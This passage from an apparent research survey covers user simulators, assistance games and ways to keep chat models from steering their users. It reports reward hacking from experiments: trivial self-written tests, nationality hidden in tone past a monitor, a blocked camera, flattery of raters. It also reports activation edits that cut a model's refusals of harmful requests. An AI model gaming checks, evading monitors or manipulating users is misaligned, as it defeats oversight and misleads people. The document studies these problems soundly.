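The fourth fault is that language models lack stable beliefs. Lin and Tomlin give the example of models that kept answering that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, though they could explain how to compare decimals in other contexts. People contradict themselves too, but often predictably, for example when a conclusion threatens their identity. If a simulator's opinions depend on which associations the wording triggers, an assistant can't learn from it how good reasons change a person's mind.

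Finally, the simulator doesn't want anything, a problem Lin and Tomlin call "shallow acting". In their example, a simulated shopper whose prompt asks for a durable, easy-to-clean espresso machine accepts the first reasonable one the assistant recommends. A real buyer might imagine scrubbing the machine every week and ask whether a lower price makes up for that. An assistant trained with the simulated shopper learns to make one plausible suggestion rather than find out what the user wants. Telling the simulator to be persistent only makes it stubborn, because it still has no reasons for refusing.

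Lin and Tomlin support the list with sample conversations. They don't measure how common the faults are or train assistants to test whether the predicted gaps appear. Google Research's *ConvApparel* independently lists several of the same faults, including unrealistic knowledge and a failure to express coherent preferences, and adds excessive patience. Using a more capable model may not fix them. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), which introduces models trained specifically to play users, found that better assistants make worse user simulators. This fits the fault about expertise, since a stronger model has more knowledge to leave out when it plays a beginner.

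### A player with a hidden goal

Lin and Tomlin's reasons are practical. A more formal argument for the same view comes from assistance games, in which a person and an assistant act in a shared environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what that reward depends on. Both players try to maximize

J = E[Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)]

where aₜᴴ and aₜᴿ are the actions of the human and the assistant at step t, and θ stands for the person's goal. The assistant never observes θ and has to infer it from what the person does. In RLHF, by contrast, people stand outside the task and supply scores.

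If the user's way of behaving stays fixed, an assistance game becomes an ordinary partially observable environment with a single agent. The user is then part of that environment, because their goal θ is a hidden part of the state and their responses are part of the transition function.

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire et al., 2020) compares such an assistant with a reward learner, in which one part estimates what the person wants and another part acts on the estimate. In one example, a robot has to bake Alice a pie while she is at the office and can't be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. An assistant can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask about the filling and then finish the pie. The reward learner can't form this plan, because the part that acts can't plan on the system learning more later.

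Suppose the three fillings are equally likely, the right pie is worth 1 and a wrong one nothing, and a question costs 0.1. Guessing is worth 0.33, while making the crust and then asking is worth 0.9. In general, a question is worth asking if this quantity is positive:

Σₒ P(o) · maxₐ E[R ∣ a, o] − maxₐ E[R ∣ a] − c

Here o is a possible response from the person, including a refusal to answer, a is what the assistant does next, and c is the penalty for asking. The first term is the value of acting after hearing the response, and the second is the value of acting now. For the ambiguous date, the total is 0.5q − 0.1, which gives the same threshold as before, q = 0.2. If the user only wants "03/04" copied into a heading, both readings produce the same draft, so the question is worth −0.1.

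A reward learner can't check whether an answer would affect its actions, because the part that chooses the questions has no information about what the part that acts will do. It might ask Alice what color she would paint her house, or where she would hide if Martians landed. Her answers would improve its estimate of her preferences, but no plan depends on them. An assistant puts off such questions until the answers would affect what it does.

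An assistant can also learn what its user wants without asking. If Alice starts collecting ingredients, the assistant can infer that she is baking and get out the mixing bowl. In *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah has a robot infer preferences from how people have left a room, before it has seen anyone act. He describes this learning as instrumentally useful, meaning that the robot learns because doing so helps it serve a goal it doesn't yet know.

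These inferences require knowing how the person generally behaves. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the assistant's new belief after the human takes an action depends on the human's entire policy, which determines how likely that action was under each possible goal. A reply of "fine" probably means something is wrong if the user normally writes enthusiastic messages, but it may mean the job is done if the user is usually terse.

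An early experiment, *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), trained an assistant together with an artificial "principal", which alone knew the task. The assistant learned to ask questions, though nobody had programmed it to. In a version with limited vision, it learned to move into the principal's view beside an object, and the principal answered by stepping closer only if the assistant should collect it. In a further experiment with people as principals, teams averaged 4.2 points, against 3.8 for people alone, but the assistants sometimes had trouble inferring the task from their human partners.

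*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* compares what ideal systems do and leaves open how developers should train them. Computing the ideal behavior is also impractical in general, because the assistant would have to keep a probability for every goal the person might have. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games, in which the person and the assistant interact many times and the assistant sees only the person's actions.

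### Building houses in Minecraft

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea in a version of the game Minecraft, where a person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier work had used fewer than 20. Both players gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose a point for each mistake.

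They first trained an assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't plan ahead, against a fixed model of a human builder. The assistant contributed 0% of the house. An assistant that doesn't know the blueprint usually puts blocks in the wrong place, so early in training it mainly learned from the reward to build almost nothing. The best tuned version contributed 7%. A partner who reacts and a shared reward were therefore not enough for the assistant to learn how to help.

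AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. One network has four outputs: what to do, how well things are going, what the finished house looks like, and what the human will do next. Before acting, the assistant uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves. One term of the training loss is −log p̂(aₜᴴ ∣ hₜ), where hₜ is the history so far, so the network learns directly from human actions it did not expect. This is close to the kind of learning from surprise that Sutton found missing in language models. It is also the opposite of masking the user's turns when fine-tuning a chat model, which leaves them out of the loss. The assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the simulated builder's actions from 200 to 158.

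The choice of simulated builder mattered too. Laidlaw and colleagues compared builders trained purely to maximize reward, builders trained to imitate 18 recorded sessions from five people, and builders that combined imitation with planning. After ten minutes, real people had completed 80% of the house, compared with 75% for the best combined builder, 41% for the best imitator, and at least 99% for the reward maximizers. The combined builders also tended to produce the best assistants. This supports Lin and Tomlin's complaint about shallow acting, since copying people's moves was not enough without planning toward the goal.

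With real players, the assistant received an average helpfulness rating of 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert. The imitation-trained assistant was fine-tuned on only nine sessions of expert help, so it was a weak baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their method with RLHF because they saw no sensible way for raters to judge a single action such as a step to the left. The experiment shows that assistance games can work at this scale, but not that they beat the usual training of chat models.

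The paper also sketches how the method could apply to chat. Messages would be the actions, and a written description of a task would be the hidden goal. One language model, perhaps trained on real chats, would play the user. Another would read the task description and judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would gain nothing by misleading the simulated user, since the judge would still give a low score if the task wasn't completed. But it could still gain by misleading the judge, and judging whether a conversation gave someone good advice is much harder than comparing a house with a blueprint.

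### What a conversational environment requires

Most of these researchers would accept that the user's next turn has to depend on the model's reply, a requirement that training on logged chats doesn't meet. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) builds this requirement into its definition by treating the user as the environment's transition function.

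The user also needs a goal that the assistant can't see. Assistance games are built on this idea. Suh and colleagues apply it to chat by giving the simulator and the judges a summary of the user's intent while the assistant sees only the conversation. According to Lin and Tomlin, this is the one feature of real users that existing simulated environments mostly cover, because prompting a simulator to be concise is enough to make it reveal the user's goal gradually.

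The user's beliefs, memory and patience have to change during the conversation, and the changes have to last. Lin and Tomlin suggest giving simulators separate long-term, short-term and working memories, so that they don't have every earlier word in view. *Simulating Users with State Alignment Beats Response Imitation* has a simulator generate the user's stance and emotion before it writes a reply, on the grounds that most simulators copy a user's style but miss the state of mind behind it. Google Research also complains that simulated users are unreasonably patient.

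Goals can also change, but the basic assistance game assumes that the person knows θ from the start. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies people who are still learning what they like by trying things. People who learned better on their own did not always do better with the assistant, and performance with assistance was linked to how much information people's choices conveyed. *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, by a co-author of the 2019 paper, gives the motivation that people often don't know their preferences in advance. In chat, a task description fixed before the first message may therefore be the wrong standard by the last one. An assistant could also help by influencing what people learn about their own tastes, but this is hard to distinguish from steering them.

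Users must be able to end the conversation. In Laidlaw and colleagues' sketch, the conversation lasts until the human ends it, and *Flipping the Dialogue* tests whether simulators end conversations as people do. Suh and colleagues let the simulator stop at any point, up to a limit of five exchanges, which covers 91% of the real conversations in their data. If each user has a one-in-ten chance of giving up at every question the model asks, only 59% of users remain after five questions. With a simulator that never leaves, the model could ask the same five questions without losing any users.

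People also leave because they have what they came for, so departure alone can't serve as the reward. The environment needs to measure whether the user achieved their goal rather than whether they liked the last message. Laidlaw and colleagues make this argument most directly and suggest scoring a coding assistant with tests the user can't see, so that it is rewarded for fixing bugs the user would miss. Their proposal is close to Silver and Sutton's demand for rewards based on consequences. Suh and colleagues' approach only partly meets this standard, because their judges know the user's intent but still rate the quality of the replies. Lin and Tomlin treat the reward as a separate problem, since the model that plays the user doesn't have to decide whether the conversation succeeded.

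The last requirement is variety. Suh and colleagues note that real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated, while role-played users are so predictable that the transition function becomes almost deterministic. An assistant trained on role-played users sees only a small part of what people do. Lin and Tomlin expect such an assistant to adapt only to typical users, or to users who write like language models.

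### Whether part of a user is enough

No simulator meets all of these requirements, but Lin and Tomlin end by suggesting that none may have to. "Partial models" could simulate just the behavior that matters for a particular task. The date example supports this idea, because an assistant has to learn only whether more than one user in five clarifies to decide whether to ask. A simulator could get this right and be wrong about nearly everything else.

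*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) questions the need for a hidden goal. Its assistant tries to empower the person without estimating what they want. Empowering them means helping them reach a wide range of future states and giving their actions a strong influence over what happens. This approach is attractive when goals are hard to infer, and it requires only an environment in which a person acts. But it's unclear what empowerment would mean in a conversation, where more options may leave someone with one pressing question worse off.

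Partial models also have to remain reliable during training. Existing simulators are already partial, and Lin and Tomlin object that an assistant can exploit whatever they leave out. For example, a tutor trained with a simulated student who gets realistically confused but never bored would learn to explain things clearly but at great length. A partial model is therefore safest where its developers can name in advance every reaction whose absence the assistant might exploit. This seems feasible for a tutor in one subject or a service desk with a fixed set of requests, but much less so for a general chat model, whose users may want a proof in one conversation and consolation in the next.

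## The view that a model should not be trained to steer its user

If a model's reward depends on what its user later says or does, the model can increase that reward by giving better help or by changing the user's mood, beliefs or standards, which also affect how the user reacts. Proponents of the third view would therefore keep users' future reactions out of the training objective.

Much of the argument comes from work on recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts and videos people see. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by learning what its users like, but also by driving away users whose tastes are hard to predict or changing the tastes of those who stay. Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for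 any change a system causes in its own future data. Such a change can be welcome, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts, but it is a kind of cheating when a system meant to predict people's interests alters them instead.

### Two assistants with equally good drafts

Suppose a user works on a report with an assistant for five turns and gets a draft each turn. Assistants A and B both write drafts of quality 6 out of 10. The user's satisfaction is 5 plus the draft's quality minus the user's standard, which starts at 7. B also adds a remark to each draft, such as "nobody expects more than this from an internal report", and each remark lowers the user's standard by 1 from the next turn on.

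| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's standard with A | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | |
| Satisfaction with A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| User's standard with B | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | |
| Satisfaction with B | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 30 |
| Score for either from a rater whose standard stays at 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 |

Training on the sum of the user's satisfaction favors B, which scores 30 to A's 20. B would still score higher, 25 to 20, if each of its drafts were a point worse than A's.

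Now suppose a rater whose standard stays at 7 scores each reply separately. Both assistants get 4 every time, so training does not favor the remarks. If the rater takes off half a point for each remark, training discourages them.

This arrangement protects the user in two ways. First, each reply is credited only with its own score, so the remark on turn 1 gets no credit for the user's higher satisfaction on turn 2. This would be true even if the user did the scoring, as long as the remark took effect only after the user had scored the reply. Second, the rater's standard doesn't change, so the remark doesn't raise the score on turn 2.

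Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe the problem in general terms. In their model, θₜ is the person's state of mind at step t, including any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how they judge what happens. Unlike the fixed goal in a basic assistance game, θ can change, and the system's actions can change it. Adding up the person's satisfaction as they feel it at each step gives the objective

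E[Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)]

In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates every later one +100. Over H steps the total is −100 + 100(H − 1), so converting Bob scores higher than leaving him alone once H is at least 3. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for a simplified setting with two states of mind, where the person can't return to the first after moving to the second. If the best long-run average score is higher after the change than without it, the change always gives a higher total over a long enough horizon, however large the initial loss.

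Judging everything by the user's original preferences doesn't solve the problem if the assistant is still trained to plan far ahead. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that maximizes his original preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now rates that life at −10 per step. The original preferences can also be bad. If Bob already believed in conspiracies when the developers recorded his preferences, the assistant would work to keep him believing in them.

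A short horizon also has problems, because a system that looks only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, which raises a reader's satisfaction now but lowers their trust later. A system that looks further ahead may avoid it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either rewards some unwanted influence or is so restrictive that the best policy is often to do nothing.

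### How a hidden incentive can return

Changing the user would improve a model's performance just as much if replies were scored separately, but separate scoring keeps the learning algorithm from discovering this. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if a behavior would improve performance, and hidden if the learner acts as though the incentive weren't there. Other parts of the development process can still reveal a hidden incentive.

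Krueger and colleagues show this with a simple prediction task. The best prediction for each of two random quantities was always 0, but a prediction above 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict at the next step. A learner trained in the ordinary way predicted 0, as intended. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners and periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. This could produce learners that made the bad prediction and so got an easier task later, although the loss function was the same. In a simulated news service, population-based training also made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

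A chat company could do the same thing by accident if it trained several versions of a model myopically, on single replies, and then released the one whose users were most satisfied after a month. That choice between versions isn't myopic, so it would tend to favor assistant B.

Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that no learner could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated news service.

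### Removing the reward for changing a person

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, the predecessor of *MONA*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) tried to separate acceptable ways of earning reward from unacceptable ones. They call part of an environment "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs are an example. Few developers would want to write a reward function for the right beliefs, so they propose giving the system no reason to influence them.

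The method relies on a diagram of causes and effects. A system has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. For assistant B, one chain runs from the remark to the user's standard to the satisfaction score. A path-specific objective removes that chain by calculating the reward as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have after some default action:

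maximize U(a, Z_ā) instead of U(a, Z_a)

Here a is the action under consideration, ā is the default action, and Z is the delicate part of the environment. If the default is a draft without a remark, the user's standard in the calculation stays at 7, and B gets 4 on every turn.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the effect with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific objective calculates the reward as if the person stays on the path, so pushing earns nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, so it still responds to where the person is but has no reason to move them.

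An assistant could treat a user's standards the same way. If the user decides that a rough draft will do, the assistant can stop polishing, but it gains nothing by talking the user into that decision. This is different from trying to keep the user's standards fixed. Krueger and colleagues make the same distinction because they don't want systems to stop people from changing their minds in response to good arguments.

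The calculation requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, which experiments generally can't determine for effects that unfold over several steps. Developers can instead simulate the person under a trusted default policy, assume a rule for how people change on their own, or hold the delicate part at its starting value. The last option, used for the rater whose standard stays at 7, is the crudest.

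Removing the incentive also doesn't prevent accidental changes to users' preferences. Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built. The simulated users' preferences still drifted, but more slowly and with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed their preferences, because users became more interested in whatever they saw.

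### Foresight through approval

A model that ignored the future completely would be a poor assistant. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose letting a person look ahead on the model's behalf. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the training objective is to choose the action a that maximizes

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

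The algorithm slightly modifies ordinary reinforcement learning. After the model acts through a whole episode, the developers split the record into single steps, add the overseer's approval to each step's reward, and run the usual training algorithm as though each step were a complete episode. A model trained this way has an incentive to control its current reward and approval, but not later states or rewards.

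Single-turn RLHF is already close to this, since it trains a model on people's approval of one reply at a time. MONA makes explicit that the approval should include foresight. With such foresight, single-turn training would be enough in the ambiguous-date example. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that if approval equals the value of everything that would follow under the best policy, myopic training finds a policy that is optimal for the whole task.

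MONA therefore depends on the kind of prejudgement that Silver and Sutton want to replace.

One of the MONA experiments resembles assistant B lowering the standard for its own work. A model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times, then code that did little more than pass it. It got a higher measured reward than the MONA-trained model, but its code did worse on good tests it had never seen.

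A second experiment used made-up loan applications. The model first summarized each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

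The MONA-trained model reached roughly that limit. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded it, although a monitor penalized any mention of nationality and almost never found one. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with suspicion. Changing only the nationality on the applications greatly reduced its score but did not affect the MONA-trained model's score.

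The protection disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues gave the summary to a separate, fixed copy of the model, let it make the decision, and used the result as the approval for the summary. The model in training soon learned to influence the copy's decisions through the tone of its summaries. Developers of chat models would face the same problem if they scored a reply by running a user simulator forward and measuring the simulated user's satisfaction. Training would again reward Assistant B's remarks, even though each reply was scored separately.

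For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues disagree with Liang and colleagues (2025), who propose reducing flattery by showing raters a simulated outcome before they judge a reply. Seeing the outcome helps raters recognize a reply that only sounds good, but it also rewards the model for producing outcomes that look better than they are.

### The cost of relying on an overseer

MONA limits what a model can learn from training to what its overseer can recognize as useful. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which expert players at first took for a mistake. An overseer who agreed with those players would have given the move a low score. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because of this drawback and because they thought the harm those systems could do was still limited.

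The limit is higher than the overseer's own ability, since judging a good move is usually easier than finding one. If the overseer scores each action by how well they could carry on from there, the trained policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as the overseer. But an overseer who is wrong about how users respond will pass that mistake on to the model. If raters expect a new way of explaining fractions to confuse students, MONA trains the tutor to avoid it. Students' success can't then correct the raters' mistake, as it could in the practice that Lin and Tomlin propose.

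A small experiment suggests that much depends on the quality of the approval. In a grid game called Camera Dropbox, an agent is meant to push one box into a hole, but it can score twice if it first blocks the camera that watches the hole. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the data released with *MONA* and found that the agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5% of cases, while the MONA-trained agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9%. The approval used to train the MONA agent came from a policy that already solved the game as intended.

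Heath then replaced that perfect approval with classifiers trained on examples of good and bad behavior. In the best such run, the agent again never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of cases. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath attributes the result to too little training. The run is therefore weak evidence about how much imperfect approval would reduce performance after longer training. The lack of cheating is also little evidence of safety, because the agent rarely managed to do anything.

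### Flattery within a single reply

Single-turn scoring can also reward steering. If assistant B's remark improved the rater's opinion before the rater gave a score, it would be rewarded immediately, and myopic training would reinforce it. Carroll and colleagues list InstructGPT's training as an example of myopic reward, but also of rewarding a person's final state of mind, because labelers judged each reply after it had affected them. They warn that, without special measures, RLHF may teach a model to win raters over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or omitting awkward facts.

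Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA can't solve this. They argue that a trick within one step is usually easier to detect than a plan spread over several, and advise developers to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. One turn of a conversation is a natural step, but a turn can be a ten-page report, which may be hard to judge. Using raters other than the user removes some of the reward for flattery, since a contractor rating the response isn't flattered by praise for the user's business plan, but it doesn't help against a confident tone that impresses everyone.

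The third view gives a good reason not to reward a reply for the user's later satisfaction, but no reason to think that current single-turn training is safe. Even without that reward, a model may plan to influence its user because it picked up the tendency elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues claim only that their method stops reinforcement learning from adding to that tendency.

### Modelling a user and steering one

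Another objection is that a model can't avoid harming people if it can't anticipate how they will react. For example, a model that can't predict that a remark will discourage a beginner has no way to choose a kinder one. Carroll and colleagues argue that ignoring the problem of changing preferences does not solve it, because most systems that deal with people will affect them even if nobody intends it. They compare ignoring the problem to the mistaken belief that an algorithm must be fair if it never sees a person's race or sex.

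This is a good argument for giving a model knowledge of its users, but it doesn't show that developers should reward the model for users' later reactions. A medical assistant might predict that a frightened patient will misread a statistic, and explain it more carefully. It could also use that prediction to choose whatever wording the patient will rate highest. The reward determines which of these uses training encourages.

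A model can learn about users without being rewarded for how they react. Developers could stop masking the user's turns in fine-tuning, or add a separate prediction loss like the one AssistanceZero used to predict its human builder's actions. Krueger and colleagues' recommender shows one danger of this, since predictions also become more accurate when people become more predictable. An algorithm that only corrects the model's predictions does not reward an earlier reply for making the user more predictable. Developers would favor such replies if they made accuracy part of a multi-turn reward, or chose between versions of the model by how well each predicted its own users.

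Deciding which changes in a user count as steering is harder. Tutors and therapists are supposed to change people. If developers treated all of a student's beliefs as delicate, a tutoring model would get no credit for teaching anything. They could instead protect only the student's standards for judging the tutor, and reward the model for the student's result in a later exam. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly suggest scoring a coding assistant with tests the user can't see. Assistant B's remarks would not raise its score on such a test, because the score would not depend on the user's opinion of the drafts.

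The second and third views therefore differ least where developers can check the outcome without asking the user. Even there, a multi-turn reward encourages some influence. In the example of the ambiguous date, asking is more useful if more users clarify, so a reward for the correct invitation would favor any wording that gets more answers, whether it is clearer or just more insistent. When someone wants consolation or advice about a marriage, every test of the outcome may depend on what the person comes to think, which the model's replies can also change.

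## Do chat models represent and predict the person they are talking to?

A user might mention her office in Ohio and, a few messages later, write "Draft an invitation for 03/04." A chat model could encode in its internal activations that she is probably American. It could act on this by writing March 4. It could also predict how she would answer if it asked which date she meant.

A model may have some of these abilities without the others. Only the prediction is a world model of the conversation. Knowing that the user is American lets the model work out the date, but it doesn't help the model judge whether she answers clarifying questions.

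### What a probe can show

Researchers look for encoded facts with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's internal activations. *Designing a dashboard for transparency and control of conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is an influential study that used probes on Meta's Llama-2-Chat-13B. Chen and colleagues needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. Their "reading" probes, applied after a prompt that asked the model about the user, were right 94% to 98% of the time, and their "control" probes, applied at the end of the user's message, were right 91% to 96%. Chen and colleagues took these results as evidence that Llama-2-Chat builds an internal model of its user.

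In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (October 2026) checked how much of this accuracy the text alone would give. Garg trained an ordinary classifier, without a language model, on counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters from the same conversations.

| Share of correct answers | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common answer | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
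| Reading probes | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Control probes | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Word counts, whole conversation | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Word counts, user's turns only | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Word counts, learned from GPT-3.5's users and tested on Llama's | 0.88 | 0.76 | no data | 0.90 |

Every reading probe scored within the margin of error of the word counts, and every control probe scored below them. The user's turns alone gave almost the same result as the whole conversation, so the clues were in what the simulated users wrote. In the last row, a classifier that had learned how GPT-3.5 plays a woman was much less accurate on women played by Llama, which shows that some of these clues were habits of the model playing the user.

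Other probes have passed the same kind of test. Garg also examined a small model that other researchers had trained on move lists from the board game Othello. A classifier that used who had placed each disc but ignored later flips got 81% of the squares right, while a probe of the model's activations got 99%. That probe recovered information beyond who had placed each disc, whereas the user probes recovered hardly any beyond the word counts.

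As Garg points out, this doesn't show that Llama-2-Chat has no model of its user. The simulators wrote each conversation to reveal the attribute, so a probe could read the user's age from a model that infers it or from one that only registers certain words. A better test would use conversations whose wording doesn't give the attribute away. A simpler test would train a probe on GPT-3.5's simulated users and test it on Llama's. Word counts score only 0.76 for gender across the two sources (last row of the table), so a probe that still scored 0.94 would be much stronger evidence that the model represents its user. Chen and colleagues trained their probes on both sources together, so the published accuracies don't include this comparison.

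### Editing the model's picture of its user

Even a convincing probe would not show whether the model uses the information it encodes. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* by changing the encoded information and observing the model's answers.

They define a model's beliefs about its user by its answers to multiple-choice questions. After a conversation, they ask the model about 13 attributes, such as gender, income, trust in AI, and whether the user's intent is benign or adversarial. They record the probability the model gives each option and average it over several wordings and orderings. They never compare the beliefs with who the users really were, because a mistaken belief can affect a reply as much as a correct one.

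The method uses two copies of the same model, with their weights frozen. The first copy reads the conversation. A matrix A compresses its activations at one layer, h, from 4,096 numbers to 128:

v = A h

The second copy gets a question about the user but never sees the conversation. A second matrix, B, adds the compressed information to that copy's activations, h₂:

h₂′ = h₂ + B v

Training adjusts only A and B to reduce the difference between the second copy's answers and the beliefs recorded earlier. Since the second copy has no other information about the conversation, v must contain whatever information from it the answers depend on. Holmov and colleagues trained the matrices on about 50,000 conversations, some from ordinary users and some from a collection of adversarial prompts.

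They train a probe on v to read the model's beliefs, and it recovers the model's answers nearly as well as a probe on the full activations. To change a belief, they subtract the average v for users the model classed as men from the average for users it classed as women, then add the difference through B. These edits changed 78% of the targeted answers in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 21% for steering with the uncompressed activations and 13% for random edits of the same size. They also changed answers about the other attributes 37% of the time. The edits did better than steering with the uncompressed activations in Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B too, but by smaller margins.

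Editing a belief also changed the model's free text, such as the protagonist of a story or the film it recommended. This is better evidence that a model acts on encoded information than any probe accuracy. The edited models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but Holmov and colleagues also cite *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong and others, 2026), which found that leading models change their behavior according to who they infer the user is, and rarely mention it.

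Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on artificial users did poorly on natural conversations. Probes trained on prompts that stated or strongly hinted at an attribute scored 0.98 or 0.99 (where 1 is perfect) on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 at recovering the model's own beliefs in natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on the same task.

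Holmov and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a standard set of harmful requests, and it refused 98% of them. When they edited the model's inferred user intent from adversarial toward benign, without changing the requests, it refused 62%. Random edits of the same size and an edit to the user's inferred gender had much weaker effects. They conclude that refusal depends on the model's representation of the user as well as on the request.

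The experiment allows another interpretation. In the adversarial prompts, the main evidence of a user's bad intent is the request itself, so the "intent" direction may partly encode that the request is harmful. The edit could then change how the model represents the request as well as the person, even though the words stay the same. The gender edit shows only that not every change to a belief about the user has this effect. Holmov and colleagues also found that the directions for benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a friendly style were almost the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 (1 would mean identical). The model may therefore represent something closer to whether the exchange is friendly or hostile in general than a specific belief about intent. A cleaner test would put the same request at the end of conversations with evidently different people and check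 whether editing the belief cancels the difference in refusals.

Most of what these models encode is also common to all users. The compressed vectors for different conversations point in nearly the same direction, with an average similarity to their center of about 0.9. The probes decode this center as a middle-income European man with no politics and benign intentions, though the models are confident only about the intentions. Holmov and colleagues think the conversations they used probably shaped this default. They found that the remaining variation between users is partly shared across the three models. When they mapped a user's vector from one model to another, the second model's belief changed to match the first's in 53% to 54% of the cases where the two had disagreed, compared with 30% for a random mapping.

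### Learning to predict the next turn

None of this shows whether a model can anticipate a reply. Patel told Sutton that a language model will predict a user's next words if asked, but that doesn't establish how good the prediction is or what kind of training improves it.

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, to predict the next turn in everyday conversations between two people. They compared two training signals. The first was a language model's score for how closely the prediction matched the real next turn in meaning and content. The second was log p(y ∣ x), the log-probability that the model gave to the real next turn y after the conversation x, which training raised directly. They tried each signal with and without written reasoning before the prediction.

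Reasoning makes the log-probability harder to use, because the model could reach the same prediction through countless chains of thought, z. Gandhi and colleagues therefore maximize a lower bound on it:

log p(y ∣ x) ≥ E[log p(y ∣ x, z)]

The average on the right is over chains of thought that the model writes. Training on it, which involves no judge, makes the person's actual words more probable after a given chain of thought and raises the probability of chains of thought that led to good predictions.

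| Training | Average log-probability of the real turn (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| None | −3.56 |
| Judge's score, no reasoning | −4.4 |
| Judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 |
| Log-probability, no reasoning | −1.72 |
| Log-probability, with reasoning | −1.24 |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, and rose most for the model that reasoned, but that model's predictions of what people really said got much worse. It had learned to write long, accommodating replies that the judge liked. In a blind comparison on 100 samples, two human annotators never preferred a judge-trained model's turn to the real one. They preferred the best log-probability model's turn 49.75% of the time, about what one would expect if they couldn't tell the difference. The figure was 47.25% without reasoning, but with so few samples the difference could easily be due to chance.

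This improves on the prediction a model learns in pretraining, but recorded conversations between other speakers still don't show how people react to the model's own remarks.

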